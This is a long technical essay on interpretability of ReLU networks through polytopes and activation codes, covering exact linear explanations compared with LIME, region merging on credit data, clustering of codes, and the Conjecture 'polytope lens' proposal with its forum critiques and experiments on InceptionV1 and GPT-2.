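Chu and colleagues call an explanation exact if it comes from a model mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent if similar inputs get similar explanations. OpenBox guarantees exactness everywhere but consistency only within a polytope. In the two-neuron network from the first section, with y = 2h₁ − h₂, the inputs (0.6, 0.39) and (0.6, 0.41) give similar outputs, −0.21 and −0.17, but lie on opposite sides of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The map is −x₁ + x₂ for the first input and x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 for the second, so raising x₁ lowers the output in the first explanation and raises it in the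 second. Both explanations are exact, but the first holds only until x₁ has risen by 0.01.

### The comparison with LIME

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale clothing photographs of 28 × 28 pixels. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and another distinguished coats from pullovers. Each had 784 inputs and ten hidden neurons, and was trained on 8,000 images. The first reached 99.9% accuracy on test images and the second 86.8%, compared with 99.7% and 83.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

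The main comparison was with LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, collects the network's predictions for them and fits a simple model to the results. On 600 test images from each pair, LIME's simple models differed somewhat from the network's predictions for boots and bags, and dramatically for coats and pullovers. Some of their "probabilities" fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox matched the network on every image, but it had to because it rewrites the same function, so the result measures LIME's error more than it tests OpenBox. The comparison is also not quite equal, because OpenBox needs the network's weights and LIME needs only its outputs.

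The consistency test is more informative. For each image, Chu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between its explanation and that of the nearest other image. A similarity of 1 means the two explanations point in the same direction. LIME's similarities were clearly lower than OpenBox's, which were 1 for about half the images. For the other half, the nearest image had a different exact explanation, even in a network with ten hidden neurons.

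In a third test, Chu and colleagues set an image's most heavily weighted pixels to zero. Removing the pixels OpenBox picked changed the predicted probability more than removing LIME's did, and flipped more labels. OpenBox could have failed this test, because its map may not hold if the altered image leaves the region. However, the networks tested had been trained with constraints that keep weights non-negative and push many of them to zero. In both networks, a single region contains more than 98% of the training images, so an altered image has a good chance of staying in the same region.

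That concentration also casts doubt on how much the separate regions contribute. In the constrained coat-and-pullover network, the main region holds 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear classifier gets 89.4% of them right. Chu and colleagues see a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which the network sets aside a few difficult images so that one linear classifier can separate the rest. But even if that classifier got every set-aside image wrong, it would still be right on about 88% of the training set, compared with 84.7% for their logistic regression baseline. So a better linear classifier than the baseline existed, and most of the network's advantage doesn't depend on having several regions.

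### Tabular data, and one applicant per region

This kind of explanation is easier to understand when the inputs are columns in a bank's database, such as income or missed payments, than when they are pixels, because each column already has a meaning. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) extracted the same maps from networks trained on tabular data and counted the training examples in each region.

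One network had four layers of 40 neurons and predicted credit risk from 35 inputs, using data published by the credit-scoring company FICO. About 7,900 training examples fell into 7,423 regions, an average of 1.06 per region, so the exact explanation for one applicant usually applies to no other applicant in the data. Of these regions, 98.2% contained examples of only one class, often a single example. In a toy problem with two noisy concentric circles, 84.9% of regions contained only one class. In a network predicting Boston house prices, 52.9% of regions contained a single house.

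If a region contains only one training example, that example barely constrains the region's coefficients. Training moves the output towards the right value at that point, but linear functions with many different slopes can pass through it. The slope the network learns depends on weights the region shares with other regions. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore call the linear maps of very small regions unreliable and recommend interpreting only regions that contain enough data.

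### Merging regions

Their remedy is an algorithm that clusters regions that are close together and have similar coefficients, attaches clusters with few examples to a larger neighbour, and fits a new linear or logistic model to the data in each merged region. The table shows the number of regions with training data in one trained network, followed by averages over 100 repetitions. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so higher is better. For squared error, lower is better.

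| Data | Regions with data | Regions after merging | Original network, test | Merged model, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | 7,423 | 1.6 | AUC 0.800 | AUC 0.805 |
| Concentric circles | 530 | 9.4 | AUC 0.917 | AUC 0.872 |
| Boston house prices | 155 | 4.0 | error 0.0074 | error 0.0079 |
| One-dimensional wave | 64 | 10.3 | error 0.049 | error 0.072 |

For the credit data, merging reduces thousands of regions to one or two without losing accuracy, and Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a logistic regression would have been enough. Merging lowers accuracy on the circles and the wave, where the true relationship is curved.

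Another test applied the method to home loans, using a network with 55 inputs and ten hidden neurons. The network had 62 regions containing data. Merging reduced these to three, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. For 85% of borrowers, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value matter most. In a second group, where 90% default, the most important input is whether the borrower is already behind on payments. In the third, mostly safe group, it matters whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis. Even before merging, the largest region's map did almost as well as the whole network when applied to all the training data, with an AUC of 0.834 compared with 0.848.

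Merging makes the explanations inexact, because the algorithm refits the models and their coefficients then describe a new predictor that usually behaves like the original network. A bank that wants a readable model can use the new predictor, but anyone explaining a decision the original network has already made has only an approximation. LIME also gives an approximation, but this one starts from the network's own regions.

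Digit classifiers show similar redundancy. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues clustered the affine maps of these networks and kept much of the accuracy, though they say their methods can't yet be used to compress or simplify networks.

Another remedy is to train networks that have fewer regions. Chu and colleagues' constraints reduced the number of regions containing training images from 78 to 3 for boots and bags, but only from 23 to 18 for coats and pullovers. Test accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points in either case. Judging by eye from pictures of the coefficients, Chu and colleagues also found that the constraints made them easier to read. The coefficients were cluttered in the unconstrained coat-and-pullover network, but in the constrained one they highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders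 of pullovers.

A more direct approach is to penalise a network during training when a slightly altered input gets a different code, which pushes boundaries away from the data. Jin and Rinard did this in 2020, and *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Jamil, King and colleagues, 2022) reports that it made networks more robust to attack. Robustness and readable explanations are different goals, but both benefit if a small change to the input doesn't change the affine map.

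### Asking "why not?"

In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use polytopes to explain why a network controlling an autonomous system chose an action and why it didn't choose a different one. To explain why it chose an action, they list the inequalities that define the input's polytope, add those under which that action scores highest, and remove the redundant ones.

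To answer "why not", the algorithm first uses a linear program to check whether the alternative wins anywhere in the same polytope. If it does, the explanation is the inequality that compares the two scores. If not, the algorithm flips digits of the code, first one at a time, then two at a time, and so on, until it finds a polytope where the alternative can win. It then returns the inequalities on which the two codes differ.

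The two-neuron network shows a weakness in that last step. Suppose the network labels an input "high" when y > 1 and "low" otherwise. The input (0.9, 0.05) has code 01 and is low. In that region y = −x₁ + x₂, which is always negative, so no input there is high. Flipping the first digit gives region 11, where some inputs, such as (2, 1), are high. The algorithm's explanation is therefore that the input is low because x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. But (0.9, 0.2) breaks that condition and is still low, with y = −0.5. The explanation would also need the inequality y > 1, because not every input in region 11 is high. Also, the polytope with the fewest changed digits isn't necessarily the closest to the input.

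A "why" explanation requires solving about one linear program per neuron, but the search for a "why not" explanation can take 2ⁿ steps for n neurons in the worst case. Woods and colleagues expect the search to stop early in most cases. An older method, PICE, computes exact counterfactual explanations from a list of all the regions, but they consider making that list infeasible even for most small networks. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't try the algorithm on a network of any stated size. They acknowledge that the explanations may not satisfy users, because the number of inequalities can grow with the number of neurons and each inequality involves every input. Other recent work uses the partition to analyse networks instead of explaining individual outputs. For example, *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (2025) studies classifiers through the graph that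 joins neighbouring polytopes.

The largest network in the experiments on exact explanations described here is Sudjianto and colleagues' credit model, with 160 hidden neurons. The obstacle to explaining larger networks this way is the length of the explanation. Computing the map at one input takes little computation even in a large ReLU network, and researchers have computed comparable matrices for language models by holding some of their parts fixed. But for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 6.3 million ReLU outputs, the exact explanation for one photograph has 150,528 coefficients for each of 1,000 classes. Describing the polytope takes up to 6.3 million inequalities, each also with 150,528 coefficients.

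### Why an exact map is not a mechanism

Even in a shorter list, each coefficient would give only the effect of one pixel's brightness. A person looking at the coefficients supplies the word "collar", and if the coat moves a few pixels to the left, the same coefficients fall on different parts of it. Tabular inputs avoid this problem because people have already chosen meaningful columns.

Even with meaningful inputs, an exact map doesn't explain how the network gets its answer. Here are two networks that both output the larger of two positive numbers:

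P = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Q = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At (3, 1), networks P and Q both output 3, and both compute y = x₁ wherever x₁ > x₂. OpenBox therefore gives the same coefficients and boundary for both. But P starts with x₂ and adds the difference x₁ − x₂, giving 1 + 2, while Q passes x₁ through and its second neuron is off. Setting the second neuron's output to zero lowers P's output to 1 and leaves Q's at 3.

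For interpretability, a mechanism has to predict the results of such interventions. The affine map can't, because multiplying all the layers together discards the intermediate steps. The spline codes keep some of that information. For example, at (3, 1), P has the code 11 and Q has 10.

### Clusters of codes

In large networks, codes are also much easier to handle than maps. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, described a ReLU network as a "model of models", in which each input switches on its own subnetwork. They proposed that similar inputs switch on similar subnetworks. To test this, they trained a network on the MNIST digits and recorded the codes of its 1,000-neuron last hidden layer for all 10,000 test images. They plotted the codes in two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar codes together, and found ten distinct clusters,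 one per digit. They saw no structure in the same layer of an untrained network, although an untrained first layer showed some.

They then classified each test image by the labels of the most similar codes. This gave 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network itself, so the on/off states alone preserve nearly all the information about which digit is in the image. They preserve less on harder tasks. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the top five guesses missed the right class 20.4% of the time using codes and 13.5% using the network. The clusters are evidence that training organises the codes, since the untrained layer lacked them. But the last hidden layer feeds directly into the classifier, so training has to make the classes separable there in some form. Finding ten clusters for ten digits doesn't show which intermediate features the network uses.

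In *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection*, Jamil, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed the codes through all 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50. For each layer, they picked the 1,000 digits most related to the class labels, measured the similarity of two images as the share of those digits on which they agree, and split the images into two groups with a standard graph-cutting method. For photographs of tench (a fish) and thunder snakes, the split was 60% accurate in the first layer (chance is 50%) and 99–100% accurate in the last three. Accuracy did not rise steadily in between, falling from 90% in layer 10 to 73% in layer 14.

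The same group had already used codes to detect adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In the 2022 study, Jamil and colleagues compared 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with attacked versions. They looked for neurons in ResNet-50 that are usually on for one kind of image and off for the other, and combined these neurons' outputs as votes to classify each image. No single neuron separated the two kinds perfectly, but five together were right 83% of the time on one type of attack. With many more neurons, accuracy on new images was about 90% for each of two attack types. This detector caught 96% of attacked images of the first type in validation, but it also flagged 14% of ordinary ones. If one image in a hundred were an attack, only about 6% of the images it flagged would be attacks.

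The 2023 detector needs only the last ReLU layer. A linear classifier using 2,048 of that layer's digits was 97.9% accurate on four kinds of attack combined, compared with 94.2% using the 2,048 ordinary activations that ResNet-50 passes to its final layer. This doesn't show that on/off states are better than magnitudes, because Jamil and colleagues selected the most useful digits out of 100,352, while the ordinary activations were unselected averages over the whole image. Against one of the stronger attacks, the ordinary activations did better on two of the three image collections.

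Both detectors treat the code as a list of features, and neither uses a polytope's shape or affine map. The attacks were aimed at image classifiers, so it is unknown how well the detectors would work against attacks designed to evade them. The 2022 study does not establish whether its method detects attacks in particular or flags any unfamiliar image.

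## The argument for treating polytopes as units of description

In a large network, the affine map of one polytope is too long to read, and a spline code is a list of thousands or millions of digits with no labels. In September 2022 Black and colleagues, a group at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed something in between. Their unit of description is a group of neighbouring polytopes whose affine maps are similar. The argument for it runs roughly like this:

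1. Many neurons are polysemantic, so a neuron is not a unit with one meaning.
2. Directions do better. But a network that stores more features than it has dimensions must use directions that interfere, and it needs its nonlinearities to silence the interference.
3. Because of those nonlinearities, stretching an activation vector without turning it can change what later layers compute.
4. A description therefore has to cover where in activation space a direction keeps its meaning.
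5. In a ReLU network, polytope boundaries mark exactly where the affine map can change, and neighbouring polytopes compute similar maps.

They conclude that a group of neighbouring polytopes is a good candidate for what interpretability researchers call a feature. They present this as a change to the view that features are directions, not a replacement for it, since similar directions usually lie in nearby polytopes. They say they are unsure whether the gain is worth the extra complexity.

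### From neurons to directions

For about a century, neuroscientists mostly tried to understand brains one neuron at a time. They had some success, such as finding cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches. There is also reason to expect meaningful neurons in artificial networks, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which may encourage training to align independent features with single neurons. But many neurons are polysemantic. Black and colleagues show one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

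Polysemantic neurons alone don't establish the second step, because they can occur without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose two neurons represent one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are orthogonal, so the features don't interfere. Describing the activations by these directions instead of by individual neurons resolves the polysemanticity, and polytopes aren't needed here.

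With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. In an example from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If a later neuron adds their outputs and subtracts 1.5, a cat ear activates only A and gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the ReLU keeps the later neuron off. A car wheel activates both A and B and gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which turns it on. Without the ReLU, every cat ear and every dumbbell would also shift the later neuron's output.

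Directions have still been useful for interpreting networks. Researchers used them to work out how InceptionV1 detects curves, and then rebuilt those circuits by hand. But Black and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which many directions that seemed to have one meaning everywhere had it only locally.

### What happens when an activation grows

On the simplest directions view, an activation's direction carries its meaning and its length carries only strength or confidence, so doubling an activation should intensify the content without changing it. This holds in a linear network, where doubling the activation doubles every class score and the same class still scores highest. But in a ReLU network, doubling the activation can push neurons over their thresholds.

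The three-neuron network from the first section shows both the effect and a complication. Its first layer computes y = 2h₁ − h₂, and its last neuron is on when y exceeds 1. Take the input (0.6, 0.3) and multiply it by t:

| t | Input | Code (h₁, h₂, g) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.3) | 010 | −0.3 |
| 1.2 | (0.72, 0.36) | 110 | −0.2 |
| 1.8 | (1.08, 0.54) | 110 | 0.7 |
| 3 | (1.8, 0.9) | 111 | 2.5 |

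If the sign of y decided the class, stretching the input would change the class, as the third step of the argument requires. But y changes sign at t = 1.33, inside polytope 110, when the change should happen at a polytope boundary. The input crosses boundaries at t = 1.11, where h₁ switches on, and at t = 2, where g switches on.

The biases cause this. Along this line in polytope 110, y = 1.5t − 2, and the −2, which comes from the bias of h₁, doesn't grow with t. Black and colleagues expect to find scale-invariant directions within each polytope. Changes in y fit this expectation, since adding (0.06, 0.03) to the input raises y by 0.15 from any starting point, provided the input stays in the polytope. But y itself does not, because it can change sign as the input grows.

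If all biases are zero, the scaling problem disappears. In the example, y would be 1.5t for every positive t, and no neuron would switch along the line. Every polytope would be a cone with its tip at the origin. Sharkey remarked in the forum discussion of the proposal that polytopes whose boundaries all pass through the origin are essentially directions.

Crossing a boundary is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of class. At most, classes tend to change where boundaries are dense, and the paper's experiments only partly supported this. Another of its results favours directions. When the activations for a photograph of a cougar were scaled up, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah, which is incorrect but is also a big cat.

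### Why neighbours compute similar maps

The fifth step has a short derivation. For typical weights, crossing from one polytope to its neighbour changes a single diagonal entry in the product A = W_L D_(L−1) … D₁ W₁. If the neuron in question switches on, the rest of the product stays as it was and the matrix changes by

A′ − A = u vᵀ

Here v is the gradient of the neuron's total with respect to the input, and u lists how much each output rises when the neuron's output rises by 1. The T turns v into a row, so each entry of the difference is one entry of u times one entry of v. The difference therefore has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of v.

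Since v is perpendicular to the boundary, moving the input parallel to the boundary changes the outputs of both maps by the same amount. When the input moves across the boundary, the changes differ only along the output direction u. With 1,000 inputs, the maps of neighbouring polytopes agree exactly on 999 independent directions of movement, and those of polytopes m crossings apart agree on at least 1,000 − m.

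But neighbouring maps that agree on most directions can still differ greatly, because the size of their difference is the length of u times the length of v, and both depend on the weights. In the two-neuron network, going from code 10 to code 11 changed A from (2, 2) to (1, 3). If the output weight of h₂ were −100 instead of −1, A would change from (2, 2) to (−98, 102), even though the codes would still differ in only one digit. Black and colleagues therefore limit their claim to networks without unusually large weights, and to what happens on average. When a forum reader asked how to measure the constraint on neighbouring maps, Sharkey suggested the Frobenius norm of their difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and conceded that this norm can be arbitrarily large if the weights are unbounded.

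The further step from similar maps to similar meanings is weaker. The authors reason that a network can treat two inputs of similar meaning alike by sending them to nearby polytopes. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that inputs in the same polytope have similar meanings. In the constrained network that Chu and colleagues trained to tell coats from pullovers, one polytope contained 98% of the training images, so it included many of each. A purely linear classifier puts every input in one polytope. In both cases, the class depends on where in the polytope the input lies.

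Black and colleagues' second argument is that networks compute approximately smooth functions, so any small enough region should have one meaning. They point out that nearest-neighbour search works for this reason. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to small balls or regions of any other shape. Polytopes are more useful than these only if their boundaries fall in informative places.

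### Do directions already cover this?

Readers of the AI Alignment Forum, where the authors posted the proposal, raised several objections, most of them in defence of directions.

A commenter asked whether normalisation creates strong pressure during training towards meaningful directions. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size each time a layer reads it. Rescaling doesn't change a feature that is a direction, but if features are groups of polytopes, it might move an activation into the wrong group. The scaling factor also depends on everything else in the stream, so a network would struggle to control it. Sharkey agreed that the idea seemed reasonable, but replied that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can coexist, and that each layer still contains nonlinearities that an explanation has to cover. Sharkey added that the team had not thought much about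 normalisation.

The example supports both of them. With an RMSNorm in front of the small network, every positive multiple of (0.6, 0.3) becomes (1.26, 0.63), which gives y = 1.16 whatever the value of t. Adding a second feature of equal strength at right angles to the first, (−0.3, 0.6), gives (0.3, 0.9), which normalises to (0.45, 1.34) and switches h₂ off. The first feature hasn't changed, but its contribution to the normalised vector has shrunk by 29% and the activation is in a different polytope. Normalisation therefore removes the problem of overall length, which was the authors' most vivid argument against plain directions, but the problem of combinations remains.

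Researchers may be able to test how much normalisation matters by removing it. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove every LayerNorm from all the GPT-2 models with only a small increase in cross-entropy loss (0.03 for the largest). The length of an activation can then matter again, so one could lengthen activations and see whether their meanings change. However, the models were first trained with normalisation, so any preference for directions that it created might persist.

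The same commenter objected that the proposal misdescribes the directions view, whose proponents do not think the network is linear. They think the spaces between nonlinear steps are interpretable, and that the nonlinear steps turn meaningful directions into new ones. The commenter saw explaining how this happens as the main job of interpretability, and cited a small network for modular addition as a worked example.

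The paper gives a partial answer. Even with the complete list of feature directions for a layer, it is hard to tell which neurons will pass their thresholds without doing the calculation, because each combination of features interferes in its own way. In Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, two features that are present can turn each other off and turn on an absent one. This isn't obvious from the list of directions and the two features present, but it can be calculated from the angles, so directions plus the ReLU do predict the failure without any mention of polytopes. Black and colleagues accept that if interference stays negligible on realistic inputs, one may be able to predict a network's behaviour without polytopes. The dispute then depends on how often interference changes which neurons are on, which can be measured.

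A stronger objection from this discussion is that even a network with random weights has polytopes. The rank-one argument doesn't resolve this, because it also holds for any weights. The case for polytopes as units of description therefore depends on predictions that distinguish trained networks from untrained ones.

*On polytopes*, a later critique, goes further and argues that an individual polytope is mostly noise. Suppose we approximate y = sin(x) by joining random points on the curve with straight lines. The length of any one line depends on where the random points fell, so we can learn almost nothing about the sine function from it. The average density of points can be informative, though, because a function that oscillates faster near zero needs more and shorter lines there. Similarly, the network's function curves sharply in regions with many small polytopes. This fits the finding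 in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why* that boundaries move from the training examples to the edges between classes. The critique compares the process to magnets glued to a loose trampoline, with a large magnet underneath. Each small magnet first makes its own dent or bump, but the sheet later settles into broad plateaus that bend only at their edges.

If that is right, polytope density is a rough measure of curvature, and the polytopes themselves aren't units of description. This is a good objection to interpreting single polytopes, but a weaker one to the proposal, which is about groups of them. Even so, using groups of polytopes instead of measuring curvature directly still needs a justification.

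In 2022, another commenter similarly suggested treating the functions from the network's input to each layer's activations as the basic objects. A polytope is then one linear piece of such a function. Smooth activation functions need no special treatment, and one can measure how much the derivative changes between two points instead of counting the boundaries between them. Sharkey replied that soft spline codes can handle smooth activation functions. The commenter had also described a feature by the inputs that most strongly activate some combination of neurons, and Sharkey answered that this was the assumption the team wanted to relax.

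The derivative is a better measure than the code of how much the computation changed. When a neuron with an output weight of −100 switches, only one digit of the code flips, but the derivative changes enormously. Between t = 1 and t = 3 in the table above, two digits flip, but only h₁ affects y, so the other neuron's switch doesn't change the derivative of y. The code does list which neurons switched, which gives some information about the route through the network that the derivative of the whole function lacks.

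### Regions that do not come apart

A forum reader asked how polytopes could supply parts that interpreters can recombine. If features are directions, one can add the direction for "taken on a sunny day" to the activation for a photograph of a duck to represent a duck photographed on a sunny day. The equivalent operation for two groups of polytopes is not obvious.

Sharkey's team had chosen clustering because it captures the single meaning of a small region, but that meaning can itself be a combination. A region might reliably contain only sunny ducks, and clustering cannot separate "sunny" from "duck". Sharkey called how to do this a major question to answer before polytopes can be really useful in mechanistic descriptions.

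The number of clusters can grow quickly with the number of features if each combination of features is treated as a whole. Twenty features that can each be present or absent need 20 directions, but they form 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, each of which may need its own cluster. Black and colleagues describe clustering as an extreme case of searching for more feature directions than dimensions, in which only one direction can be active at a time. They defend it by arguing that if every combination of features interacts differently with the thresholds, then every combination behaves like a separate feature. But they don't think clustering is the best possible approach, and they expect the interactions to have some structure that researchers could learn.

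The forum reader suggested a repair. Sunny photographs might share the states of certain neurons, and switching those neurons to the same states in the duck's code might make the duck sunny. This could fail because the edited code may be one that no input produces. In the small network, switching off h₁ in the code 111 gives 011, which is one of two such codes. A more careful method would have to find edits that give codes some input can produce.

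Sharkey proposed looking for directions in the space of codes. Because a code can cover several layers, a direction in this space would describe a bundle of neurons that tend to switch together along a path through the network. If different bundles had no neurons in common, one could understand the network by adding them up. But Sharkey strongly expected the bundles to overlap and interact, and didn't know how to deal with that.

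The paper also sketches what a finished explanation might look like, under the name representational flow. A network sometimes has to bring together inputs that are far apart but mean the same thing, such as two very different photographs of cats, and sometimes has to separate inputs that are close together but mean different things. An explanation would trace how groups of polytopes converge and diverge from layer to layer.

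The two-neuron network gives a small example of convergence. The distant inputs (0, 1.4) and (2.8, 0) from the convexity example both give y = 0.8, but their midpoint gives 1.5. A single affine map that gives 0.8 at both ends would also give 0.8 at the midpoint, so this kind of convergence needs more than one polytope. But a single affine map can also bring distant points together if it is constant along the direction in which they differ, and it can separate nearby points if its coefficients are large. An account of the flow would have to show which of these mechanisms the network uses, and the paper only sketches the idea.

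### Does the architecture force features to be linear?

More recently, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argued in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer's design leaves little alternative to representing features as directions. They start from the parts that read the residual stream linearly. These include the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the stream into a score for each possible next token, and the matrix that determines what an attention head copies from one position to another. They prove that any feature such a part can decode must occupy the same subspace in every context.

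If a linear reader can recover a feature from the activation h, it does so by computing w·h for some fixed vector w. Two contexts with the same value of the feature must give the same w·h, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. For a "France" feature, the activation must therefore have the same component along w whether the text mentions Paris or Marseille.

The theorem assumes most of its conclusion, because it covers only features that a linear reader can decode and doesn't establish that a network's features are of this kind. The assumption is reasonable for the last layer, since the unembedding is linear and the prediction has to pass through it. It is harder to justify in the middle of the network, where many of the readers are MLPs, which are nonlinear.

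Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The network reached about 95% accuracy on validation examples, but a linear classifier trained on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear classifier succeeded too. They infer that information must lie along directions if a linear layer reads it, but can lie along directions without having to if a nonlinear layer reads it. By the same reasoning, information that one layer passes to a later MLP need not lie along a direction. An MLP begins with a linear map, but so did the MLP in the experiment. They exclude nonlinear gating, such as the query and key scores in attention, from their claim.

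They also tested whether a class's name gives its direction by using the activation for a name such as "France" to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The best attention head in Llama 3 8B sorted descriptions of six kinds of animal with 84% accuracy and sentences expressing six emotions with 52%, where guessing would give about 17%. In GPT-2 Small, the best head scored 25% and 17%. The emotions result is odd because GPT-2 Small's output probabilities picked the right emotion 50% of the time. The model evidently had some of the information, but no single head revealed it along the direction of the name. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, since they are for the best of many heads.

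All of this is consistent with the polytope lens, because Black and colleagues allow for directions that keep their meaning along all or most paths through a network, but it does shift the burden of proof. If a later layer can read a feature with the same fixed vector in every context, grouping polytopes doesn't help explain how the network stores that feature, though polytopes could still help explain how an MLP computes it.

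Two of the researchers behind the polytope lens have since moved to other units of description. Sharkey turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They use directions again, with the advantage that "sunny" and "duck" can be separate entries.

But even perfectly linear features need not form a dictionary. In *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, Bushnaq imagines a model that stores 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, each have a direction, and "elephant" is a weighted sum of all fifty. Later parts of the model can read off either "elephant" or "furry". A dictionary of 1,050 entries, one for each animal and attribute, cannot reproduce an elephant's activation with each entry at its correct strength. The elephant entry accounts for the whole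 vector, and so do the attributes together, so including both makes the sum twice as long as it should be. One reader replied that the attributes are then the real units and an elephant is just a common combination of them. Bushnaq answered that a circuit can read the elephant direction directly and attach facts to it, so it has as good a claim to be a feature as any attribute.

Parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey and others introduced in 2025, splits a network's weights into components and looks for a small number of them that suffice to process each input. It doesn't require a dictionary of activations. In the elephant example, one component could respond to the animal and another to its size, even though the directions for the two overlap. The basic units are then parts of the network's weights, whereas directions and polytopes both divide up the space of activations.

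## Experiments on an image classifier and GPT-2

Black and colleagues derived three predictions from the argument for polytopes and tested them on two trained networks. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and GPT2-Small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Nobody seems to have directly repeated these first experiments on the polytope lens, although later studies have tested parts of the same ideas. The team concluded that the evidence supported their first two predictions and only partly supported the third.

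### Grouping activations by similarity

The first prediction is that a polysemantic direction overlaps with several monosemantic regions, one for each of its meanings. Black and colleagues first looked for the regions by clustering activations with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that identifies areas where points are denser than in their surroundings. It determines the number of clusters automatically and can leave isolated points ungrouped.

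The text for GPT2-Small came from the test set of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers, books and code. Sharkey said in the forum discussion that the team took six evenly spaced tokens from each 1,024-token sequence, skipping the first 100 tokens. They clustered the vectors formed by all 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer. For InceptionV1, they took one vector per image, containing the outputs of all the filters in a layer at one fixed position.

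Most of the clusters looked monosemantic to the researchers. In InceptionV1, some corresponded to particular kinds of animal. In GPT2-Small, a cluster in the first layer contained the word "is" and its contraction, one in layer 4 contained dates, and one in the last layer contained multiples of ten, written as words or digits. Later layers also had clusters for DNA strings and specific emotional states.

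Clustering spline codes instead of activations gave similar results, using the Hamming distance (the number of digits in which two codes differ). Early layers grouped "http" with "https", and later ones grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. Codes covering the last three layers produced a cluster of references to figures and tables in scientific papers.

GPT-2, however, uses GELU, which isn't piecewise linear, so these codes don't identify true polytopes. They only record whether each neuron's pre-activation is above or below a chosen threshold. The GPT-2 results therefore show similarity between lists of signs, and only the InceptionV1 experiments involve true polytopes.

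Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that codes cluster by meaning, since a code discards the size of every activation. They explain that a code still imposes many linear constraints, which together confine the activation to a small region. A standard result about random hyperplanes makes the finding even less surprising. If hyperplanes pass through the origin at random angles, the expected share that separates two vectors is the angle between the vectors divided by 180°. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with such hyperplanes, the codes of two activations 30° apart would differ in about 512 digits, and the codes of two at right angles in about 1,536. A layer with random weights would therefore produce codes that preserve much of the similarity in its input.

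The experiment lacks a control that feeds the same activations into an MLP layer with randomised weights and clusters the resulting codes. If those clusters were just as clean, the trained layer's boundaries would have contributed nothing to the cleanness of the original clusters.

The team also judged the meaning of the clusters by eye, and such labels can be uncertain. They labelled one cluster as words followed by commas, but added "(or conjunctive pronouns?)". Repeated text may make some clusters look more coherent than they are. Of the five passages printed for the "is" cluster, three come from the same stretch of dialogue. A fairer test would remove duplicates and ask people to sort the passages without knowing which came from the same cluster. A forum reader reported that the maintainer of an HDBSCAN package advises against applying it directly to vectors with as many as 768 entries.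 Black and colleagues expect any algorithm that groups nearby points to work, which would be easy to check.

An earlier study, *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021), used K-means to cluster the codes of five convolutional networks trained on the MNIST digits, then compared the clusters with the digit labels. The clusters matched the digits with 98–99.95% accuracy for four of the networks, but only 70% for the fifth. Classifying each image by the most similar codes was at least 98.6% accurate for all five. The match between clusters and digits improved with longer training, so training helps to organise the codes. But these networks had learned to separate the same classes that were used for scoring. GPT-2 has no such classes, so scoring its clusters would require labels from elsewhere, such as parts of speech or topics.

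### Does one direction split into intervals?

A forum reader distinguished two claims that the clustering could support. The first is that a network gives similar inputs similar activations. The second is that a single polysemantic direction splits into intervals, each with its own meaning. The reader found the first intuitive but thought the second would be surprising and strong evidence for polytopes. The team clustered whole vectors, so their results support only the first claim.

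The clustering experiment doesn't distinguish between two ways a neuron could respond to both dog noses and metal poles. In the first, noses might give the activation (1, 3) and poles (1, −3). Clustering separates these easily, but the first neuron outputs 1 for both, so its value can't be used to tell which is present. In the second, the first neuron might output 1 for noses and 3 for poles. A neuron in the next layer with a threshold of 2 could then respond to poles alone, and a polytope boundary would separate two meanings along one direction.

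As worded, the prediction is only that the meanings of a polysemantic direction correspond to monosemantic regions that have a nonzero inner product with it, which doesn't require this kind of splitting either. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every region has a nonzero inner product with almost every direction, so the prediction could hardly fail.

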